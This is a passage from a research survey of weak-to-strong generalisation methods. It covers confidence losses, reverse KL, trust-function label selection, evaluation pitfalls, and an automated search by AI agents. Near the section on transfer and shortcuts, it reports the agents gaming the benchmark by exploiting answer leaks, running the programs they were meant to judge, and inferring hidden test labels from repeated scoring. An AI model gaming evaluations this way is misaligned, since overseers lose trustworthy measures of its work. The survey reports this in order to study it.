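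When a teacher and student share starting weights as well as data, the teacher may pass on traits as well as errors. In the subliminal-learning experiments of Cloud and colleagues (2025), a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats only continued number sequences. A student from the same starting model, fine-tuned on those numbers, sometimes came to name cats as its favourite animal. Filtering the labels by content would not catch this, because the numbers never mention cats. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public.

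A weak teacher and a strong student normally differ in size and so cannot have the same starting weights. Shared starting weights are therefore an unlikely source of the errors that students inherit in weak-to-strong experiments. They are a more realistic concern in self-training, where the teacher can be an earlier copy of the student.

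## Training choices meant to reduce imitation, and how well they work

When a student uses what it learned in pre-training to correct its teacher's errors, its answers contain information that the labels lack. Burns and colleagues tried to use this information by adding an auxiliary confidence loss, a term that rewards the student for being confident in its current answers, including those that contradict the labels. They describe it as regularisation towards what the model had already learned in pre-training.

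### The auxiliary confidence loss

Adding the term is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy training with a different target:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's answer.

The teacher's label is the probability it gives to "yes", and the student's answer is its own current probability rounded to 1 or 0. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Take two inputs whose true answer is "yes":

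| | Teacher's label | Student's answer | Target at α = 0.25 | Target at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher wrong, student right | 0.3 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.825 |
| Teacher right, student wrong | 0.7 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.175 |

When α, the weight on the student's own prediction, is 0.25, both targets stay on the teacher's side of one half. When α is 0.75, both are on the student's side, so training overrides the teacher's label where the student is right but reinforces the student's mistake where it is wrong.

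Once α exceeds one half, the target stays on the same side as the student's answer, however confident the teacher is. The labels therefore have much of their effect early in training, when they establish which task the student should perform. After that, the loss should help if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher, and do harm if it is usually wrong.

A student that trains on its own answers could drift towards answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the inputs count as "yes". This relies on their datasets containing equal numbers of both answers. The adjustment made little difference for most models and datasets, but a significant difference in a few cases.

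With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so this gain did not come from tuning on the largest model. The loss also beat prompting with five weakly labelled examples.

With the confidence loss, students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. In a handful of settings, a student matched the true labels more often than it matched its teacher's. The confidence loss also reduced the damage from late training. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the best point raised PGR by only about 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 for plain fine-tuning.

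Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also did not help, or hurt performance, on some datasets where the two models were close in size or where larger models did worse even with true labels. The second row of the table suggests that this is because the student's own answers are less likely to be better than its teacher's in these cases.

### Ordinary regularisers

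Burns and colleagues also tried several standard ways to restrain the student, none of which gave a significant improvement:

- Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and dropout.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), with a range of settings for how tightly it restricts the weights.
- A loss designed for noisy labels, of the same form that Liu, Dong and Lei later used in their second round of training on spurious correlations.
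- Averaging the model's weights over the course of training.
- Training only a new final layer first and the rest of the network afterwards, to protect the pre-trained features.

The researchers did not fully tune these methods, so some could still work. They also note that their student models were already poor at copying the teachers, and that regularisation may matter more for a student that copies well.

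In the linear models, by contrast, a penalty often helped. But in Moniri and Hassani's analysis, an ordinary penalty helps only if the teacher's own penalty was too small, which may not have been the case for Burns and colleagues' teachers. Ordinary weight decay also pulls a model's weights towards zero rather than towards their pre-trained values, so it may weaken the student's existing knowledge as well as the errors it learns from the teacher.

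Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slows the memorisation of random labels. But the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments learn many of their teachers' errors as general patterns, and there is no particular reason to expect dropout to suppress these.

Another experiment shows that reducing imitation is not enough to improve accuracy. With random noise added to the teacher's labels, students matched the original labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. A student gains only if the labels it fails to match are mostly wrong. The confidence loss uses the student's own answers to target wrong labels, which a general restraint on imitation does not do. These results therefore count against the idea that any restraint at all produces weak-to-strong generalisation, but they are compatible with regularisation that favours what the student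 already knows.

### Smaller steps

Plain fine-tuning on chess puzzles worked best when teacher and student were close in size, so Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which each student becomes the teacher of a slightly larger one. They trained two intermediate-sized models before the final student, using 50,000 new puzzles for each step. As the gap between teacher and student grew, accuracy levelled off with plain fine-tuning but kept rising with bootstrapping, and the largest students gained most.

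Bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling. This is probably because PGR did not fall on those tasks as the student grew, so there was less to gain from splitting a large gap between teacher and student into smaller ones.

Later results on chess are more modest. Uzunoğlu and colleagues started with Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher and trained a chain of successively larger students, ending with one of 14 billion parameters. Using the intermediate students raised the final student's score from 38.1% to 39.1%. Each student can inherit errors from the one before, and plain fine-tuning doesn't remove them between steps.

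### An open replication

EleutherAI's Llama 3 8B students beat a half-billion-parameter Qwen teacher on all 21 datasets that remained after the group excluded four on which all the models had almost perfect scores. The group also looked for ways to increase the gain.

The confidence loss outperformed plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. Two standard significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so this is weak evidence of a real effect. EleutherAI estimates that its models correspond to the range of sizes where Burns and colleagues also found little effect. The replication therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the large gain they reported with the largest students.

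The other changes had mostly negative results:

- Relabelling: the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. Even a perfect copy should do no worse than the first student, and one that copied imperfectly might do better. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement.
- Other losses: one penalised uncertain answers without rounding them, and another trained only on examples where the student was unsure. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.
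- Probes: the group fitted simple classifiers to the student's activations and the teacher's labels. It then used them to answer the test questions directly, to discard the 10% of labels they disagreed with most, or to replace all the labels. All three did poorly compared with plain training, although the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets.

Under EleutherAI's Bayesian interpretation, changes like these should give more weight to the student's prior. Repeatedly relabelling the data would then move the student towards the function its prior most favours, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

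The group suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, which would explain why so many different methods failed. This may hold only for these tasks and model sizes. In later work on other data, with a teacher of the same size and a smaller student, better methods recovered far more than plain training did.

### Reversing the loss

A different approach keeps the teacher's labels and changes how training measures the student's distance from them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and its value depends on which of them comes first. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of q and the student gives it p, then

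forward KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

reverse KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises the forward version. We can see the difference in how strongly each version pulls on the student's log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The forward pull is q − p. The reverse pull is p(1 − p) times the difference between the teacher's log-odds and the student's. Their sizes in three cases are:

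| | Teacher's q | Student's p | Forward pull | Reverse pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure teacher, undecided student | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| Unsure teacher, undecided student | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sure teacher, student sure of the opposite | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The forward version pushes hardest to change the answers on which the student firmly disagrees with the teacher. The reverse version mostly leaves those answers alone and changes the ones on which the student is undecided. Like the confidence loss, it protects firm answers, including wrong ones. With more than two possible answers, it also tends to concentrate the student's probability on one answer that the teacher rates as likely, instead of spreading it over all of them.

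*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the closely related reverse cross-entropy in GPT-2 models on harmlessness data. It reports that the confidence term helped slightly, and that with this term included, students trained with the reverse loss consistently beat those trained with the ordinary loss. Xu and colleagues also found that adding reverse cross-entropy consistently improved results. In their theory, the reverse loss is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty, which could explain the improvement. The theory also suggests that students are more likely to surpass their teachers when the students' predictions are more decisive, which supports the confidence loss.

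The reverse loss changes how the student learns more than the solution it is trained towards. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that a student that can match its teacher exactly still minimises reverse KL by doing so. Any advantage must come from the student being unable to match the teacher exactly, or from training that ends before it has done so.

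*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this limit when training models to write solutions. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote its own attempts, and training used reverse KL to bring its next-word probabilities closer to those of a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Reinforcement learning had made the teacher much better than the student at competition mathematics. The student came close to the teacher's average score but did not pass it.

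They then changed the target. At each step, a model gives every possible next word a score, which the softmax function turns into a probability. The new target score was

student's original score + α × (teacher's score after reinforcement learning − teacher's score before it).

If reinforcement learning made a word more likely for the small model, the target makes it more likely for the large model too. Habits and mistakes that the small model had both before and after reinforcement learning cancel out in the subtraction.

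| Average accuracy | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 54.8% |
| Small model after it (the teacher) | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| Student before training | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| Student trained to match the teacher | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| Student trained on the difference | 51.8% | 60.9% |

The student surpassed its teacher in mathematics and nearly matched it in code. In another test, Yu and colleagues used the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, neither trained with this reinforcement learning. The student's mathematics score rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the two models scored only 14.9% and 1.7%. A student can thus benefit more from what a weak model has learned than from the weak model's answers.

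Park and colleagues go further by removing the teacher as a training target. A program checks the student's answers, and the teacher only adjusts the strength of parts of the resulting update. The student learns faster and can surpass the teacher, but the method needs a source of correct answers, which researchers normally assume is unavailable in weak-to-strong training.

### Selecting which labels to trust

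Researchers can discard labels that are probably wrong instead of changing the loss. The simplest way is to keep only the labels the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% in each class. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but no longer helped when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues looked inside the teacher for a better signal. Their trust function is a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on multiple-choice questions with known answers, then applied it to the teacher's labels on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. The student learned only from the labels with the highest estimates. For the largest students in two model families, average accuracies were:

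| | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on the teacher's most confident labels | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Trained on labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on the same number of true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The OLMo result is more informative because random weak labels had already brought the Qwen student close to its ceiling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's accuracy, not from the teacher's. By that measure, random labels recovered 12% of the possible gain for OLMo2-13B and the trust function recovered 96%. The PGR figures would be 0.83 and 0.99, a much smaller difference, because PGR also counts the untrained student's existing lead over the teacher.

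In chess, students trained on selected labels sometimes did better than students trained on the same number of official answers. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of the test puzzles with selected labels and 39.9% with official answers. The researchers examined three possible reasons:

- Easier puzzles. The trust function favoured them. Choosing random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty helped two smaller students but not the two largest ones.
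- Official answers that are not the best moves. A chess engine often rated a selected move above the official answer it contradicted. But such contradictions made up less than 5% of the selected labels, and replacing them with official answers lowered the largest student's score only to 43.6%.
- More consistent training. The selected examples pulled the student's internal representations in more similar directions, so each update was more coherent.

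The largest student's 43.6% is still well above 39.9%, so the choice of puzzles helped it even when every label was official. In the same comparison, the students with 4 and 8 billion parameters did slightly better with unselected puzzles, so puzzle choice cannot explain the method's success in general.

Selection also made bootstrapping more effective. With a trust function at each step, the chain of students raised the final score from 44.1% to 48.2%, while the chain without selection gained one point.

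The method needs some true labels, preferably for a task similar to the target task. For the multiple-choice questions, these labels came from another benchmark, but for chess they came from the same collection of puzzles as the test. The trust function worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Removing wrong labels can also remove the examples a student most needs. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that simple filtering in mathematics can lower the quality of the remaining questions, leaving the student weak on hard ones. They therefore improved both the labels and the questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% with some models. The trust function favours easy puzzles, which carries a similar risk, although it did not lower the average scores in chess.

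### An automated search for better methods

The search for a good method is a natural task to automate because there are many possible methods and their results are uneven. In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave this search to a team of AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The three tasks were to judge which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that was different or harder.

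The human baseline, a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task, was the researchers' best result from four existing methods:

- Training on all the weak labels.
- Training on the labels that the teacher was confident about.
- Eliciting the student's knowledge without any labels.
- Training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the PGR of 0.97. They worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained models, submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR, and shared their findings.

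The agents did much better when each began with a different, loosely described research direction. Otherwise, they quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow made them less effective.

#### Estimating the teacher's error rate for each example

One of the agents' methods reached 0.78 by treating each label as evidence whose reliability varies. It first prompts the untrained student to choose the better reply, using several prompts and both orders of the replies, and takes the average preference as a prior probability. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of input from the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two models agree.

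Bayes' rule combines the label with the prior. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such inputs,

P(A is better) = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31,

so the new label favours B. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, the result is 0.77 and the label favours A. The student trains on these corrected probabilities. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and the method repeats this cycle twice.

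The method uses no true labels. It chooses the error rates that make the teacher's labels most probable given the student's prior. Because this prior is a second source of information, the method gets around the limit on learning from labels whose errors depend on the input. Relying on the prior also prevents the method from detecting mistakes that the two models share, since it treats their agreement as evidence that the label is right.

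#### Keeping labels that similar inputs share

Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation. It uses the untrained student's activations to place every input in a space where similar inputs lie close together, and adds up four scores:

- Whether a simple classifier trained on other examples predicts this label from the activations.
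- What share of the nearest inputs have the same label.
- Whether the input lies in a densely populated region.
- Whether the teacher was moderately sure. The method treats extreme confidence as a sign of a shortcut and very low confidence as a sign of noise.

The neighbour score uses the expansion argument to filter labels. An isolated error differs from the correct labels around it, so the method tends to discard it. If the teacher is wrong about a whole region of similar inputs, the wrong labels match one another and the method may keep them. The first score has the same weakness, because a simple classifier can also predict errors that follow an easy pattern.

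EleutherAI had tried filtering labels by their neighbours and found no benefit. Several differences between its filter and the agents' could explain this. EleutherAI usually discarded a tenth of the labels, while the agents discarded half, used additional scores and worked with a different dataset. The agents could also refine their method by repeatedly checking its test score.

#### Transfer and shortcuts

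To see whether the methods depended on the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best to the other tasks. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. Anthropic gives the results:

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | 0.75 | worse than no improvement |

The best method's result on code is still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method relies heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

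Wen and colleagues also tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They found the model's initial preferences on this data too weak to correct the labels. With a prior of 50%, the formula's corrected label always favours the teacher's choice, and only its strength changes. A better way of asking for the model's preferences might help, as they tried only a simple choice between A and B. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method tested here the agents' most effective, but its PGR of 0.78 was well below their best, so the result is weak evidence about the methods that scored highest.

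The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some exploited regularities in the data that gave away the answers, and some ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Because they could submit predictions as often as they liked, they could pick lucky training runs and work out some of the hidden test labels from changes in the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and as they closed old ones, new ones kept appearing. Capping submissions stopped the behaviour only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

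The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, even for a legitimate method, because it was the best of many methods scored on the same test set. The transfer results are better evidence, since the agents developed these methods on the chat data. In a later project on other alignment problems, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents sent their trained models to a separate evaluator that kept the held-out data isolated.

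## What the experiments can and cannot show

PGR is a ratio of two differences, so it becomes unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. Suppose a teacher is 70% accurate, its student 72% and the strong ceiling 74%, and the last two figures could each be off by a point. The measured PGR is 0.5, but the true value could be as low as (71 − 70) ÷ (75 − 70) = 0.2 or as high as (73 − 70) ÷ (73 − 70) = 1.0. With the same teacher, a student at 80% and a ceiling at 90%, the range is only 0.43 to 0.58. One point is roughly the standard error from a test of 2,000 questions, and any differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

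### What PGR leaves out

Averaging PGR over several runs can make the problem worse. Suppose that in each of three runs the weak model scores 70% and the student scores 72%, while the ceiling scores 71%, 74% and 77%. The three PGRs are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.29, which average 0.93, but the PGR calculated from the average accuracies is 0.5.

The ratio is also misleading when the ceiling is below the teacher. If a student has 65% accuracy, its teacher 70% and the ceiling 60%, the PGR is 0.5, although the student is worse than its teacher. This could easily happen with students that have had little pre-training. Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting plain accuracy for their hundreds of partly trained models.

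PGRs from different studies may not be comparable, because researchers compute them from different scores. Burns and colleagues used accuracy, EleutherAI used AUC, and Dong and colleagues used the amount by which the error exceeded its lowest possible value.

Burns and colleagues intended the strong ceiling to represent "everything the strong model knows", but it is only the result of one way of training on true labels. The averages in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* show how much the choice of baseline and ceiling matters. The trained students there were 82.5% accurate:

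| Baseline | Ceiling | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (79.2%) | Strong model trained on true labels (86.3%) | 0.46 |
| Teacher (79.2%) | Either that model or the teacher is right (89.2%) | 0.33 |
| Student before training (75.1%) | Strong model trained on true labels (86.3%) | 0.66 |

PGR also does not show which errors the student corrected. Take three students of a teacher that answers 700 of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly. The strong ceiling is 90%:

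| | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the teacher was wrong | 33% | 45% | 80% |
| Accuracy where the teacher was right | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agreement with the teacher | 90% | 83% | 62% |

Student A copied two thirds of the teacher's errors and made no mistakes where the teacher was right. Student C is equally accurate whether its teacher was right or wrong, so it seems to rely on its own knowledge and might have done just as well without the labels. Readers cannot distinguish these students if a study reports only performance gap recovered (PGR).

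The two accuracies in the top rows would be more informative, along with the raw scores used to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR) and the spread of those scores across training runs. Burns and colleagues did report the student's agreement with the teacher separately for questions the teacher got right and wrong.

Dong and colleagues suggest a further measure for practical use, the outperforming ratio. It is the error of a strong model trained directly on the true labels used to train the teacher, divided by the error of the student. If the ratio is below 1, training the strong model on those true labels without a teacher gives a lower error and takes less compute.

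### Tuning on answers that would be missing

Researchers developing weak-to-strong methods have mostly used true labels to decide which versions work. Nobody would have those labels in the situation the experiments are meant to represent. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked against true labels many times while developing their methods.

Using the correct answers to choose between methods inflates the results even if nobody trains on those answers. Suppose ten methods are equally good, and each measured accuracy has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The method that scores highest will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is four points, that adds nearly 0.4 to the performance gap recovered (PGR).

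To limit this effect, Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks out of the development process, so selection probably did not produce the large gain from the confidence loss on those tasks. This precaution protects less well against selection in the choice between methods. Their headline results use the confidence loss for language tasks, bootstrapping for chess and extra training on conversations for reward modelling, and they needed true labels to find out which method suited which task. Chess and reward modelling had only one dataset each, so they could not confirm the choice on an unseen task of the same kind.

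Choosing when to stop training raises the same issue, which EleutherAI avoided by using only the teacher's labels to decide. The group still concluded that someone would need to verify that a model had generalised as intended, and that this requires a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision. In Wen and colleagues' automated search, unlimited scoring on the test set in effect made it a validation set.

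Using the teacher's labels to choose between students can be misleading. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) studies small models that estimate where someone is looking. Students trained on a vision-language model's labels had an average error of 0.172 when scored on labels of the same kind, which looked better than the 0.210 of students trained on human annotation. Their error was 0.325 when scored against the human annotation.

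### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show in general whether a student has improved on its teacher. In their example, every input consists of three independent coin tosses u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth is either ½u + v or exactly the opposite. The average squared errors are then:

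| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | 3 |

Both columns have the same inputs, teacher's labels, student and misfit of 1, but the student is worse than its teacher in one column and better in the other. Without true labels, any rule for telling the two cases apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

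This does not contradict the misfit inequality of Charikar and colleagues, which assumes that the student can represent the truth. The student here cannot, because the truth depends on v. In a linear model that met this condition, the gain would equal the misfit, but one cannot tell from unlabelled data whether the condition holds.

A few true labels may be enough, however. For a student like this one,

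gain = average of (teacher² − student²) − 2 × average of [truth × (teacher − student)],

where "teacher" and "student" stand for their outputs. Only the second average needs true labels. In the example, teacher − student is v, and the truth times v is positive for every input in the first case and negative for every input in the second. A single correct label would therefore settle the matter. In general, Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed depends on how large the gain or loss is and on which directions of the truth remain unknown.

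In classification, a student and teacher that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so comparing their accuracy only requires checking their disagreements. Student B above disagrees with its teacher on 170 questions and is right on 135 of them, or 79%. Checking 50 random disagreements would normally be enough to show that the student is right on more than half of them. A random sample of all the questions would need about 300 questions to include 50 disagreements. However, human checkers may find the disagreements unusually hard to judge, because they are questions on which a strong model contradicts its supervisor.

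### Pre-training leakage and human teachers

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments could be easier than supervising a system that outperforms people. The first is pre-training leakage. The students' pre-training text probably showed people doing the same or similar tasks. A future system might learn some abilities without ever seeing a person demonstrate them, for example through reinforcement learning, and those abilities could be harder to elicit. The researchers suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. They partly address the objection with their AlexNet experiment on image models.

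Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a task on which language models clearly outperform people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify the man's. Five annotators were 60% accurate on the test questions. The model reached 80% both with true labels and with internal coherence maximization, a method that uses no outside labels. The method searches for a set of labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another.

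The experiment elicited an ability that exceeded the annotators' own. This is only partial evidence against the leakage worry, since the model's training data may include many posts by bloggers who mention their sex.

The researchers also prompted the model with the annotators' labels, and it failed to reach its full accuracy. This comes close to a real weak-to-strong test, because the teachers were human, the student was stronger and the answers were known. But almost any method would have struggled with these labels, because there were only 48 of them and they were 53.8% accurate. Even if the errors were random, the square law implies that learning the same thing would take about 170 times as many of these labels as correct ones.

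Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, gave human teachers a larger role. They paid workers to write answers to 1,000 instructions in one to two minutes each, and fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on those answers. Workers then had up to a minute to choose between each original answer and a new one from the trained models. They preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions. For example, one worker had described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped natural forest, and the model's answer explained the method correctly.

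This suggests that students can improve on hurried people as well as on small models. But the judges were also under time pressure, and their preferences don't measure accuracy. Ye and colleagues also caution that haste may not produce the same errors as a task beyond the supervisor's ability.

In the experiments with small models as teachers, fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers produced students that beat their teacher, but further training on the teacher's comparisons between answers added little or nothing. This second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer. When the penalty for moving away from the earlier model was weak, the student overfitted the unreliable comparisons, and when it was strong, the student could not change enough to correct the errors it had already learned. Success with weak labels in one stage of training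 may therefore not carry over to the next.

### Imitation saliency

The other gap Burns and colleagues name is imitation saliency. They worry that future models will predict human mistakes more easily than today's students predict the mistakes of small models.

*HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) tests how readily models pick up human errors. People had assigned degraded or unusual images to one of 16 categories, and Hou fine-tuned four vision-language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on either these human choices or the correct labels. Hou then tested the models on images from a separate experiment with different observers. When an observer had been wrong, the models trained on human choices gave the same wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than those trained on correct labels.

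For two of these models, Hou also replaced each image's human choices with the average for its class or with choices for a similar image. On unseen kinds of image from the original experiment, models trained on the real choices almost always predicted people's choices better than models trained on the replacements, so they had learned something about which images mislead people. But in the separate experiment this advantage disappeared or reversed, and models trained on correct labels usually predicted people's choices better overall.

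Models can learn human mistakes that carry over to new images and people, but the effect here was small. It may be much stronger in larger models that judge text, because pre-training data contains far more evidence about how people write and argue than about which blurred images they misread.

There is also evidence that human opinions can distract models from the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked a model which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, then added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most elicitation methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. When the model was asked whether political statements were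 factually correct, the answers from nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues studied methods that use either no labels or labels for an easier task, so their results are not about weak-to-strong training. They are still relevant because many of the same datasets and assumptions recur. The usual benchmarks contain few features that are more salient to a model than the truth, which Canavan and colleagues argue makes success on them look too easy. They also found that most methods were poor at detecting malicious commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues also relies on balanced answers. Without true labels, such failures could go unnoticed.

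### How to tell the mechanisms apart

The explanations for weak-to-strong generalisation make different predictions about what happens as training changes. The table gives the simplest version of each:

| Mechanism | More pseudo-labels | Longer training | Larger student | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise cancellation | Accuracy rises towards the ceiling | Little change until the student memorises individual labels | Little change, unless the student becomes able to predict the errors | Flip true labels at random to match the teacher's accuracy: the gain should be the same |
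| Early learning | In a single pass, the gain grows and then shrinks | Accuracy peaks, then falls towards the teacher's | Depends on how quickly the student learns the task and the errors | Train on entirely random labels: the teacher's errors should take almost as long to fit |
| Neighbour consistency | The gain remains | The gain remains while the student stays consistent | The gain grows if larger students are more consistent | Remove the correctly labelled neighbours of some errors: the student should correct fewer of them |
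| Representation mismatch | The gain grows, then levels off | The gain remains if the student cannot represent the errors | The gain shrinks if the added features resemble the teacher's | Use an equally accurate teacher from another model family: the gain should be larger |
| Elicitation | Most of the gain comes from the first few labels | The gain levels off, or shrinks if the labels overwrite existing knowledge | The gain grows with what the student knows | Test the student without the labels: it should already do well |

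The first three columns of predictions overlap too much to identify a mechanism. On the language benchmarks, for example, PGR rose with student size, as we would expect from either elicitation or greater consistency. The rise and fall in reward modelling could reflect early learning or the gradual loss of existing knowledge. Several mechanisms may also operate at once. The controls in the last column are more decisive, but researchers have applied them unevenly.

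Burns and colleagues ran a control with matched random label flips, as did Xu, James and Ryu. The results rule out noise cancellation as the whole explanation. EleutherAI's replication did not include this control.

Zhang et al. and Arpit et al. used random labels to study memorisation in image classifiers. The main experiments on weak-to-strong fine-tuning include no comparable run, so they do not show how long a pre-trained student takes to fit labels with no pattern. Canavan et al. put random labels in prompts to see how much worked examples help even when their answers carry no information.

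Some studies also measured how well the student performs without the weak labels. Burns and colleagues reported zero-shot results, from prompting without examples, for seven language tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the student's accuracy before training, and Wen and colleagues tuned both a zero-shot baseline and a label-free one. EleutherAI reports no such score, so its positive values for performance gap recovered (PGR) do not show how much its students could already do.

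A low zero-shot score does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that pre-trained models often did no better than guessing on three benchmarks, even with a carefully optimised prompt. Their label-free method matched training on true labels on two of the benchmarks and beat training on crowdworkers' labels on the third, which involved choosing the better of two chat replies. Label-free elicitation is therefore a stricter control than zero-shot prompting. If it does as well as weak-to-strong training, the teacher's labels may have contributed little.

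They also built a task that a model could not solve without labels. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, and the label-free method did no better than chance. The task could also test weak-to-strong training. If a student learned the preference from partly wrong labels and corrected some of the errors, it would have learned the task from the labels, and elicitation could not be the whole explanation.

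In their three main tasks, Burns and colleagues used teachers and students from the GPT-4 family. EleutherAI also found the effect with a Qwen teacher and a Llama student, so it does not require a shared family. To test whether using different families helped, EleutherAI would have had to train the same student with an equally accurate Llama teacher. Xue and colleagues compared many more teachers, but these differed in accuracy as well as representation. The similarity study adjusted for accuracy statistically, which gives weaker evidence than holding it fixed.

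Lang and colleagues estimated how many errors had correctly labelled neighbours, but they did not remove those neighbours to test whether the student relied on them to correct the errors. Their comparison of two students supports this idea less directly than such a test could, because the students' representations also differed in other ways.

Yao and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training while keeping the architecture fixed, a control that the others lack. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and plotted the spread. But the experiment does not isolate elicitation, because the teacher and student came from the same model family and pre-training may change a model's consistency and representations as well as its knowledge.

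### What the theorems establish

A theorem shows that a gain follows when certain conditions hold. It does not show that the conditions hold for a particular language model, or that the gain there has the same cause. The main results depend on quite different conditions:

| Result | Assumptions about the data and models | Assumptions about the target | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Squared error, and a convex class of students | The student can represent it | The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit |
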